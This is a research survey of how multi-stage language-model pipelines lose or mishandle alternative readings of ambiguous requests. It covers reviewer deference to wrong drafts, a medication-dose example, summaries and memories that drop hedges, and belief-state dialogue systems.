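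Several studies suggest that a language model often gives only one reading of a request even when it can handle others. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested each model on 120 ambiguous database questions. Models could correctly answer between 49% and 66% of the readings they had left out when the question stated those readings clearly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but that this seldom affects how they answer by default. A stage that is given the user's words may therefore also need an explicit instruction to check for other readings.

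Using a different model for the later stage might also help. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that models differ in how many of a question's valid answers they produce, and that larger, more capable models tend to produce more. A second model might produce the project reading where the first produced only the office reading, whereas a second call to the same model is more likely to repeat the mistake.

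Even a stage that could find the right answer alone may follow a wrong message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewing model the evidence it needed, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database, and compared its answers with and without a draft answer from another model. Across five reviewing models and five benchmarks, they found 2,667 cases in which the reviewer was usually right without the draft. Seeing the draft led it to a wrong answer in 297 of them (11.1%). The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark.

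In 77 of 82 such errors examined, the reviewer had adopted the draft's specific wrong answer. Neither telling the reviewer to prioritize its evidence nor having it answer before seeing the draft reduced the problem. An ambiguous request could make the reviewer even more likely to adopt the draft's error, because the user's words also support the wrong reading.

The re-derivability study found a similar effect in one model. With all three later stages re-grounded, Phi-4 solved 58.3% of the problems when the faulty message was present. When meaningless text of the same length replaced that message, Phi-4 solved 82.5%, the same as without the fault. But Qwen3-14B solved 60.0% with the faulty message and only 40.8% with the meaningless text, so hiding the earlier message is not a reliable repair.

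Gong and colleagues also found that hiding messages can lower accuracy. Removing correct drafts lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points across the benchmarks where they tested this, while removing wrong drafts on database questions raised it by 10.9 points. Removing drafts would therefore help overall only if the system could identify wrong ones fairly reliably. For database questions, about two thirds of the drafts it removed would have to be wrong.

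Prompting a model to consider several interpretations has had mixed results. Tran and Kiela tested a version of their single-model system that identified ambiguities, proposed interpretations and chose one before answering. With a budget of 500 reasoning tokens, this lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points, although it often helped Gemini models. The test questions required several facts and were not chosen for their ambiguity, so the result mostly shows how much looking for other readings hurts accuracy when there may be none.

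In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible interpretations of a request with an answer to each. The training rewarded models for covering the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for not inventing alternatives to clear ones. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did. Passing such a list through a pipeline would keep the other readings available to later stages, as long as no stage along the way reduces it to a single answer.

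## When two stages read the same word differently

In the mathematics pipelines, later stages lost accuracy because they lacked the original problem, and Bu and colleagues recovered much of that accuracy by re-grounding them. But two stages can have the same full text and still interpret it differently. The meaning of words such as "previous" and "tomorrow" depends on the reader's reference point in time, and each stage may use a different one.

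In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) studied this problem in a common type of pipeline. One model writes a draft, a second criticizes it, and a third uses the criticism to revise it. Each stage receives everything the earlier stages received and wrote.

### Which dose is the previous one?

In the main example, an assistant recommends changes to a patient's medication. Its instructions require every recommendation to name "the previous dose to revert to if adverse effects occur". The patient's record lists "Previous Dose: 15mg" and "Current Dose: 20mg", and shows that the increase took place six weeks ago.

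The drafting stage proposes 25 mg and lists 20 mg as the dose to return to. The checking stage flags the 20 mg as an error and gives the previous dose as 15 mg. The third stage then has to determine which figure is right.

Each reading is defensible on its own. The patient in the record is taking 20 mg, so the "previous" dose there is 15 mg, and that field has the same name as the dose in the instructions. The draft describes a change to 25 mg, so the previous dose there is 20 mg.

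Only 20 mg fits the purpose of the instruction. A doctor would need the fallback dose after the patient reacted badly to 25 mg, and undoing that increase means returning to 20 mg. Returning to 15 mg would also undo the earlier increase and could reduce the dose more than necessary.

If the third stage accepts the objection, the pipeline replaces a correct dose with a wrong one, and the patient would have been better off without the checking stage. In the opening section's example of calendar and financial quarters, either reading would have worked if both stages had used it, but here the stages could agree on 15 mg and both be wrong.

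### Testing the stage that decides

Ekekezie wrote ten examples with this structure, including others about a thermostat setting, a software version and a mortgage rate. The draft and the criticism were fixed texts and only the third stage was a live model, so differences in the results came from that stage. The model had to judge whether the criticism was correct, but did not revise the draft.

Each example had three versions, shown here for the dosage case.

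| Version | Fallback dose in the draft | Criticism | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right draft | 20 mg | Objects that the "Previous Dose" field says 15 mg | Reject the criticism |
| Wrong draft, reason given | 15 mg | Explains that undoing the change means returning to 20 mg | Accept the criticism |
| Wrong draft, no reason given | 15 mg | Objects to 15 mg without explaining why 20 mg is right | Accept the criticism |

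The study covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ekekezie ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Each of the 21 combinations of model and effort judged all 30 texts 20 times.

Plain accuracy would be misleading because the criticism is right in 20 of the 30 texts. A model that accepted every criticism would score 67% without considering the dose at all. Ekekezie therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of verdict:

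balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of wrong criticisms rejected + share of right criticisms accepted)

A model that accepts everything gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5. Rejecting everything also gives 0.5, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 on average.

### Results from 0.156 to 1.000

The table shows how often selected models gave the right verdict.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right draft | Wrong draft, reason given | Wrong draft, no reason given | Balanced accuracy |
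|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.2, highest | 94.0% | 99.5% | 89.5% | 0.942 |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 81.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 57.5% | 98.0% | 67.0% | 0.700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 33.5% | 83.0% | 27.5% | 0.444 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 0% | 42.5% | 20.0% | 0.156 |

GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning level. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at both levels tested, and at low effort it cost about 5% as much per verdict as GPT-5.2 at its highest level. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.979 and 1.000, but it may have had an advantage because it had helped write the texts.

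A score of 0.156 is far below what guessing would produce, so GPT-5.2 without reasoning must have been responding to something in the text, probably the field name. A model that always relied on the "Previous" field would accept the criticism of 20 mg, reject the criticism of 15 mg, and get every verdict wrong.

GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted all of the checking stage's wrong criticisms and rejected 69% of the correct ones. Simple deference can't explain this, because a deferential model would accept nearly every criticism.

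When the draft was wrong, GPT-5.2 at high effort gave the right verdict 98% of the time if the criticism included the reason, but only 67% of the time if it did not. A checking stage that explains its reading may therefore help the next stage more than one that only reports an error.

### Models that follow the field name

The third stage also had to explain each verdict. Ekekezie had a separate model classify the explanations for all 2,383 wrong verdicts, and many of them included the correct reading before dismissing it. When the draft was wrong and the criticism gave no reason, 544 of the 895 explanations for wrong verdicts included the correct reading, that reverting means returning to the value before the proposed change. In all but 23 of those 544, the third stage followed the field name anyway. When the draft was right, about two thirds of the explanations for wrong verdicts left out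 the correct reading.

In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was judging a draft plan for undoing a software update. It called a return to the current version "logically the correct action in a real-world deployment", but still accepted the criticism because the draft called that version "previous" and the record called it "current". This objection was partly about wording, and the draft could have avoided the clash by saying "the version running before this update".

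The criticism also came with four labels: an error category ("hallucinations"), a subtype, a risk level and a statement that the problem was a real error. Ekekezie repeated the experiment without the labels. Balanced accuracy rose in 15 of the 21 settings and fell in 5. Only four of the changes were statistically significant, and all four were improvements. The largest raised GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy at high effort from 0.700 to 0.815.

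Ekekezie suspects that the labels distracted the models from the substance of the criticism. For example, GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected one correct criticism because the error was not a hallucination. Without the labels, it still rejected the criticism, this time because the draft matched the "previous" field. The experiment removed all four labels together, so it can't show which mattered.

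### How far these results extend

A model could score 1.000 without working out when the fallback would apply. In all ten examples, the right answer is also the value in the "Current" field, so the model would only need to compare the draft with that field. A better test would include records in which the field differs from the right answer, for instance because nobody had updated it after the latest change.

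Some of the wrong verdicts may also be reasonable. In nine of the ten examples, the criticism that gives no reason contradicts itself by rejecting 15 mg as the previous dose and then citing the record as listing that same dose. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed that the draft should have named 20 mg but marked the criticism as incorrect because the criticism's reasoning was confused.

The study tested one word in ten invented examples, and the results depended heavily on the example. Averaged over the 21 settings, models rejected the wrong criticism in 86% of runs about the thermostat but only 34% of runs about the mortgage rate. Ekekezie collected the data in February 2026, and newer models have since replaced all six models tested. Because the first two stages were fixed texts, the study can't show how often real stages would disagree this way.

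### Replacing relative words with exact ones

Ekekezie advises builders to state, at every stage, what words like "previous" refer to. The instructions could specify "the dose the patient was taking just before this recommendation", and the draft could include "20 mg, the dose before the proposed increase". Ekekezie did not test this fix, but it would remove the need for later stages to interpret "previous".

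If a user writes "tomorrow" on Monday and a later stage runs on Tuesday, that stage may take the word to mean Wednesday. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) examines what agents do after a pause in a conversation. It gives separate scores for whether a model's reasoning recognizes that a date has passed and whether its advice takes this into account. Ekekezie's results support this separation, since models often mentioned the right reading and then ignored it.

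*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for the long-term memory of AI agents, includes a rule for recording relative dates. If the date of the conversation is known, "yesterday" becomes "yesterday (2026-06-08)". Vague words such as "recently" can stay as they are, and the rule forbids inventing dates.

A stage also commits to one reading when it replaces a relative word with an exact value, such as "yesterday" with a date. If it calculates the wrong date, the error is precise enough to look like a fact in later stages. Keeping "yesterday" beside the date reduces this risk, because a later stage that has the date of the conversation can check the calculation.

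### Doubting an answer and replacing it

In a working pipeline, the third stage would also have to write the corrected draft. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, treat doubting an earlier answer and correcting it as separate abilities. A stage should leave a right answer unchanged, but if the answer is wrong, the stage can keep it, correct it or replace it with another wrong one.

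Nilayam and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science questions. In the debate method, three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and could revise their own over several rounds. In the self-review method, a model reviewed its own answer once. The researchers counted every changed answer as a sign of doubt, although a model may also change its answer because of a slip in recalculating.

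Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong. The table shows some of the debate results.

| Model and questions | Answers changed | New answers that were wrong | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 11.9% | 94% | −9.0 |
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 21.0% | 84% | +8.5 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 9.2% | 79% | −1.0 |
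| gpt-oss-120b, hard mathematics | 3.1% | 73% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level science | 1.7% | 53% | +5.4 |

A high share of wrong replacements does not necessarily lower accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. GPT-4.1 improved by 8.5 points on competition mathematics even though 84% of its new answers were wrong. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that some of this gain came from taking a majority vote among the three copies' answers.

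Accuracy falls when a stage changes right answers to wrong ones. Nilayam and colleagues report that changes to answers that were already right made up less than 2% of all changes, but their own results suggest a higher share. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and about 34% of the new answers were right. Those corrections alone should have raised accuracy by about 7 points, yet it fell by 2, so about 9 points must have been lost. The scoring program could not read some answers, but these stayed below 6%, so they can't account for the whole loss.

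These rates may overstate how hard it is to repair a misreading. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, whereas a stage that rejects 15 mg has one obvious alternative, 20 mg. The models were also older, mostly ran without extended reasoning, and received no new evidence between attempts. The newer coding agents in *FeatureArc* repaired most of the errors they noticed.

### Valid format and sound evidence

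Many pipelines automatically check that each stage's output is in a format the next piece of software can read. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested whether output that passes this check is also based on adequate evidence.

The test used one model, GLM-5.2, and 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance agency. The first stage made a decision, the second audited it and the third tried to resolve any problems. Rahman ran each case with its original evidence and with three damaged versions of it. A stage succeeded if its output had a valid format and the model judged the case valid.

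| Evidence | Valid format: decision, audit, resolution | Success: decision, audit, resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51%, 52%, 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% |
| Shortened, with details lost | 85%, 80%, 72% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Parts missing | 58%, 68%, 53% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Conflicting information added | 79%, 88%, 63% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

With the original evidence, every output in a valid format also counted as a success. With damaged evidence, more outputs had a valid format, but none counted as a success. A builder who tested only on good inputs could therefore wrongly conclude that passing the format check reliably indicated sound work.

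The format results are limited because only about half of the outputs had a valid format to begin with, which left a lot of room for improvement. The increases with missing evidence were also small enough to be due to chance.

The zeros also depend on the model's own judgment. If important evidence is missing, the model may be right not to call the case valid. The zeros therefore don't show that the pipeline made wrong decisions about the complaints.

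The audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its validly formatted outputs on damaged evidence. The final stage resolved none of the 112 cases in which its output was validly formatted. Rahman points out that a stage may detect a problem without having the information or authority to fix it. The study covers a single run, so it can't show whether a different final stage, such as one that could look up the missing evidence, would have done better.

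### What checking each stage alone can find

Checking each stage separately can find invalid formats, unsupported claims and faulty calculations. It is less useful when each stage's work is sound but the stages interpret the same word differently. In the dosage example, a check of the draft would confirm that the patient was taking 20 mg before the proposed change, and a check of the criticism would confirm that the "Previous Dose" field contains 15 mg. Neither check would settle which dose the instruction requires.

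Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, measured a related problem within single answers. Annotators found faulty reasoning in 684 of 2,598 answers to questions that need several facts. In 539 of the faulty answers, at least one step lacked support, so a perfect check of each step would have caught the fault. In the other 145, every step was sound, but the reasoning addressed the wrong question or did not lead to the answer given. For example, one model correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, but then named *Please Give* as the film whose director was born first.

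Automatic tools that compare claims with the evidence caught at most 11% of the 145 cases when set to flag no more than 5% of sound answers. At the same setting, comparing the reasoning with the question caught 67% of the 51 cases in which the reasoning was aimed at the wrong target. But these questions each had one clear answer. If a question is ambiguous, reasoning that follows either reading could pass this check.

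*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) proves when checking each component separately is enough to keep a combined probability forecast consistent. Suppose one component gives the Republican candidate a 0.6 chance of winning and another gives the Democrat 0.6 in the same election. Each number is possible alone, but the two can't add up to more than 1. When each component supplies its own part of the forecast, separate checks guarantee a consistent result only if no rule links the parts.

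The same logic applies to readings. Let A be the set of acceptable readings for one stage, B the set for another, and J the set of pairs that work together. Separate checks are enough only if

J = A × B

which means that every acceptable reading for one stage works with every acceptable reading for the other. If "last quarter" can mean a calendar or a financial quarter, A × B contains four pairs. Only the two in which the stages agree belong to J, so the two mixed pairs would pass separate checks and still produce a wrong report.

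A check of the combined result can detect a clash without showing which stage is right. Kotawala's repair moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent values. If one of the two candidates must win, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 become 0.5 and 0.5, but this adds no evidence about the election. Asking a language model to combine the forecasts did not solve the problem in Kotawala's tests.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a pipeline for industrial incidents in which a wrong diagnosis can lead to a coherent repair plan for the wrong problem. Its revised version adds a final agent that looks for contradictions among the other four agents' outputs. If all four accept the wrong diagnosis, there may be no contradiction to find, but the final agent also receives the original incident description and can still compare the diagnosis with it.

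## Summaries and late corrections that leave the first reading in place

A final agent can compare a diagnosis with the original incident description only if the system has kept that description. In long conversations, many systems replace the history with a summary to save space, and later stages work from the summary. If the summary states a guess about the user's meaning as a fact, those stages have no record that the request could be read another way.

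A first reading can also persist when the system has deleted nothing. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to polish a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant takes the review to be a board meeting and writes in an upbeat, strategic style. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The assistant accepts the correction but edits the board memo instead of writing a new one. It adds root causes and remedies, but the memo still presents the failure as a learning experience and stays vague about operational details.

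### How several readings become one

Lin and colleagues treat a conversation as a gradual estimate of what the user wants. Let D be the conversation so far, z a possible reading and c a later clarification. By Bayes' rule,

p(z | D, c) ∝ p(c | z, D) × p(z | D)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the board meeting and the postmortem each start at 0.5, and the user's second message is 50 times as likely if the memo is for a postmortem. The postmortem then rises to 50/51, or about 0.98, and the board meeting falls to 0.02.

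The assistant may instead behave as if the board meeting were certainly the right reading before the evidence justifies it, and that reading still shapes the answer after the correction. Lin and colleagues call this early posterior collapse. They can't observe the probabilities inside a model, so they look for contamination, meaning traces of the rejected reading in the wording, content or structure of the final answer.

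Taken literally, the equations mean that no clarification could change the reading, as in the Phoenix example. But the models in the study revised about 91% of their answers after a correction when they could see the full conversation, so the equations describe an extreme version of an effect that was only partial.

### The same information in a different order

The main test used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each began with an ambiguous request that a later message clarified. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the answers. The table shows how often the final answer did what the user wanted.

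| How the model received the information | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Putting the ambiguous request first lowered success by 7.2 points for Pro and 9.7 for Flash, although both orders gave equivalent information. Pro met about 74% of the explicit constraints in either order, so its extra failures seem to involve something other than those constraints, as with the tone of the memo.

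The next table covers only conversations that began with the ambiguous request. A contamination score of 0 means the judge found no trace of the old reading.

| Task | Success | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption is harder to remove from code because it affects the interfaces, data structures and order of operations. A writer can often fix a wrong assumption by changing one paragraph, but a wrong assumption about a function's input may affect every part of a program that calls the function. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. The coding tasks may also have been harder in general, which could explain much of their low success rate.

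Contamination probably accounts for a minority of the failures. When the models worked from the full conversation, 57% of answers failed, and the average contamination score across all tasks was 0.177. If the judge gave only whole-number scores, at most about 18% of answers contained any trace of the old reading. Contamination also did not consistently rise when the ambiguous request came first.

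### Recency and a judge that is also a test subject

Lin and colleagues do not rule out a recency effect as an explanation, since models sometimes give more weight to the latest text. In its simplest form, this effect should have helped when the ambiguous request came first, because the clarification was then more recent. But a recent clarification could also draw attention away from details in the original request. That possibility fits Flash better than Pro, since Flash met fewer explicit constraints in that order (71.8% against 75.7%).

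Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own answers as well as Flash's, but a constant preference for its own could not easily explain the drop, because it would raise Pro's scores in every order. Pro also gave Flash higher success scores than it gave itself. A more serious problem is that a model that leaves boardroom phrasing in a postmortem may also miss it when judging one, which would make the contamination scores too low. Lin and colleagues recommend repeating the tests with human judges and other model families.

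An earlier study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), tested 15 models and found that performance dropped by an average of 39% when users revealed a task over several messages instead of all at once. It also found that models made early assumptions and relied on them too heavily. That study measured overall performance, while Lin and colleagues looked for what remained of an assumption after the user had corrected it.

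### When a summary becomes the record

In all of these tests, a single model could see the whole conversation. Lin and colleagues also tested using a summary or a ledger to record the state of the conversation. In the ledger, the model kept a single explicit account of the task.

| Method | Success | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
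| Single-state ledger | 44.6% | 0.295 |

Summaries raised both success and contamination. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled, but only 5.0% contained the wrong reading. Settling the question was therefore often harmless in these tasks, and a shorter, clearer record may have helped the model in other ways. The ledger had the highest contamination of the three, perhaps because its format allowed only one account of the task.

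A summarizing prompt in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) tells the model that its summary will replace the full history and must leave out guesses and anything uncertain. For the memo request, this should keep "board meeting" out of the summary, but it would also exclude a note that the user had not yet said what kind of review it was. A later stage would have to detect the ambiguity again from the word "review", if the summary still contained that word.

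*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that summaries made an agent answer more often but less accurately, especially when the agent no longer had the original messages. The paper also examined 15 failed cases and found summaries that made definite claims about ambiguous information, though so few failures can't show how common the problem is.

Doubt can also disappear gradually. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined text, including chest X-ray reports, that language models repeatedly paraphrased or simplified. The rewrites changed how certain the statements sounded, but standard measures still rated the rewrites as very similar in meaning to the originals. An automatic similarity check between two stages could therefore miss a change from "may be pneumonia" to "is pneumonia".

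### What happens when a memory drops "probably"

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how a later stage treats a claim that has lost its hedge. The tests used memory products, which extract facts from conversations and store them. One product, mem0, turned a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into a stored statement that Alice had administrator clearance. An agent then used that statement to decide whether to grant Alice's access requests.

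To isolate the effect of the wording, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 81% of requests when the claim was "Alice's clearance is admin" and none when it was "Alice is probably an admin". The same change lowered the rate for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, only from 81% to 40%. Most of the models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement of fact, so keeping a hedge in the record does not guarantee that the next stage will take it into account.

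Corrections worked well when the memory products received them. When Alice's loss of administrator access came up later in the same conversation, both products updated the record, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. A clearance level may be easier to correct than the framing of a memo because the new value can replace the old one.

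Kwon also instructed the memory system to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty. On hedged remarks, the agent then wrongly granted 10% of requests instead of 45%, and referred 70% for review instead of 35%. It still acted on users' confident statements. Adding an "unverified" label to a confident statement was less reliable, and with mem0 the models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests. These were small, constructed scenarios, but they suggest that a summary should make the claim itself tentative, as in "the review may be a board meeting".

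### Starting again after a correction

Telling models to start again should help if the problem is that they edit an answer built on the wrong reading. Lin and colleagues tested this with a rollback instruction, which told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and average contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The additional experiments of this kind had only 200 trials in total, so the 10-point gain represents at most ten tasks. Most answers still failed, even with no measured trace of the old reading.

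They also compared four policies for responding to an ambiguous request.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two-phase | 0% | 0 |

Under the two-phase policy, the assistant settles the open questions before starting any work, then writes the answer from the clarified request. For the memo, it would ask what kind of review it was and wait for the user's reply before drafting. Asking first also prevented wrong commitments, but some contamination remained. The groups were probably very small, since 3 out of 11 is 27.3%.

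Every task in these tests was ambiguous by design, so the results can't show how often the two-phase policy would lead to unnecessary questions about clear requests.

Starting again is harder in a pipeline than in a single conversation. If an early stage has recorded "board meeting", a later one may already have searched for board templates and written an outline from them. Discarding only the draft would leave the record, the search results and the outline in place. The system would have to find everything that depended on the wrong reading and redo it, much as Mohr and colleagues' database pipeline reruns the stage that caused an error. Lin and colleagues leave testing agents with tools and memory to future work.

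Asking a model to keep several readings in mind did not solve the problem. It produced an average contamination score of 1.029, although part of this may be because an answer listing several readings has to mention the rejected one. Keeping five readings instead of one raised Pro's success from 4.7% to 19.1% but lowered Flash's from 22.6% to 5.0%. All four rates were far below the 43.2% average with the ordinary conversation. A list of readings needs a reliable way to update their probabilities and drop those a correction has ruled out.

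### Belief-state dialogue systems

Designers of telephone systems had worked on this problem much earlier, because speech recognition often made mistakes. In 2007, Williams and Young described a dialogue system that keeps a belief state, a probability for each thing the caller might want. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews this approach. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden.

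After each thing the caller says, the system updates its belief b:

b′(s′) = k × P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here s is a possible state of the conversation before the update, including the caller's goal, and s′ is a possible state after it. The system's last action is a, and the speech recognizer's output is o. The sum runs over all the earlier states and allows for a caller who changes their mind. The constant k makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

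Suppose a caller names a bus stop twice and the recognizer returns a low-confidence result both times. In the illustrative figures below, we assume that the two attempts are independent and that the stops were equally likely at the start.

| Stop | Support from first attempt | Support from second attempt | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

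With one-best passing, the system would receive A the first time and C the second, and would never consider B. The belief state combines both attempts, making B much more probable than A or C. It handles corrections the same way. If the system asks about stop A and the caller says no, A becomes less probable and another stop becomes the most probable, so the system needs no special procedure to undo its first choice.

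Young and colleagues report a test with simulated callers asking for tourist information. When few errors reached the dialogue system, a conventional system did as well as two belief-state systems. With more errors, both belief-state systems did better, including one that chose its actions with hand-written rules. The conventional system received only the top interpretation of each utterance, so some of the belief-state systems' advantage may have come from receiving more interpretations rather than from how they tracked them.

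*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) compared three systems that answered calls from the public about buses in Pittsburgh. Young and colleagues identify two of them as belief-state systems.

| System | Calls completed correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 60.3% | 43.8% |
| Belief-state, Sys3 | 64.6% | 42.5% |
| Belief-state, Sys4 | 71.9% | 35.7% |

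The 4.3-point difference between Sys3 and the hand-coded system could be due to chance. Sys4 had a clearer lead, but it also made fewer recognition errors, probably in part because it asked callers for one piece of information at a time. Comparing calls with similar error rates is more informative. Both belief-state systems did better than the hand-coded system when recognition was poor, but the hand-coded system did slightly better when recognition was good. The three systems differed in many other ways, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the belief state.

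The method suits a bus service because the system needs only a few details, such as two stops and a time. Even then, the combinations can exceed ten billion, so practical systems group similar goals, drop unlikely ones or track each detail separately. A request to polish a memo has no such fixed list, and it could be ambiguous about the audience, the tone, the purpose or something nobody listed in advance.

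### Storing several readings of open-ended text

In *NRR-Phi*, Saito (2026) proposes a store that can hold several readings without requiring a fixed list of details. Each record contains a piece of content, its context, a weight, and notes such as the content's source. A system could store "board meeting" and "engineering postmortem" as separate records and produce an answer without deleting either. Unlike Kim, Barker and Porter's packed representation, the store is a flat collection of weighted records.

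Saito first tested whether the system could fill such a store, using 68 sentences. Forty of them contained words such as "but" or "maybe", and simple rules split the sentences at those words. This usually produced two records, though a sentence containing "but" does not necessarily have two readings. For ambiguous sentences such as "I saw her duck", the rules produced only one record. Language models listed about two readings on average for these sentences, but nobody systematically checked whether the readings were correct.

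A second test examined what happens to the weights when the system updates the store. Saito measured their spread with entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally weighted readings and 0 for a single reading. An update fails the test if it lowers entropy by more than 0.1 bits:

H(after) ≥ H(before) − 0.1

Subtracting 0.1 from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 leaves 0.7 and 0.1. The weaker reading's share falls from 20% to 12.5%, and entropy falls by about 0.18 bits, so the update fails. Across 2,740 measurements, subtracting a fixed amount failed in 1.7% to 17.8% of cases, depending on the amount. The other rules never failed, though some, such as a rule that leaves every weight unchanged, could not have failed.

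Saito states that these tests do not show that the stored readings are correct or that the store improves a system's answers. The entropy test can also miss the loss of the most likely reading. If the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, deleting the first record raises entropy from 0.92 to 1 bit, so the update passes.

The test would also reject a proper response to a correction. If the two readings of "review" start out equally likely and the user's clarification raises the probability of the postmortem reading to 0.95, entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.29. This drop is correct under Bayes' rule, but it is seven times what the test allows. The test is therefore useful only while the user's meaning is still unclear, and the system needs a separate rule for deciding when a clarification has settled it.
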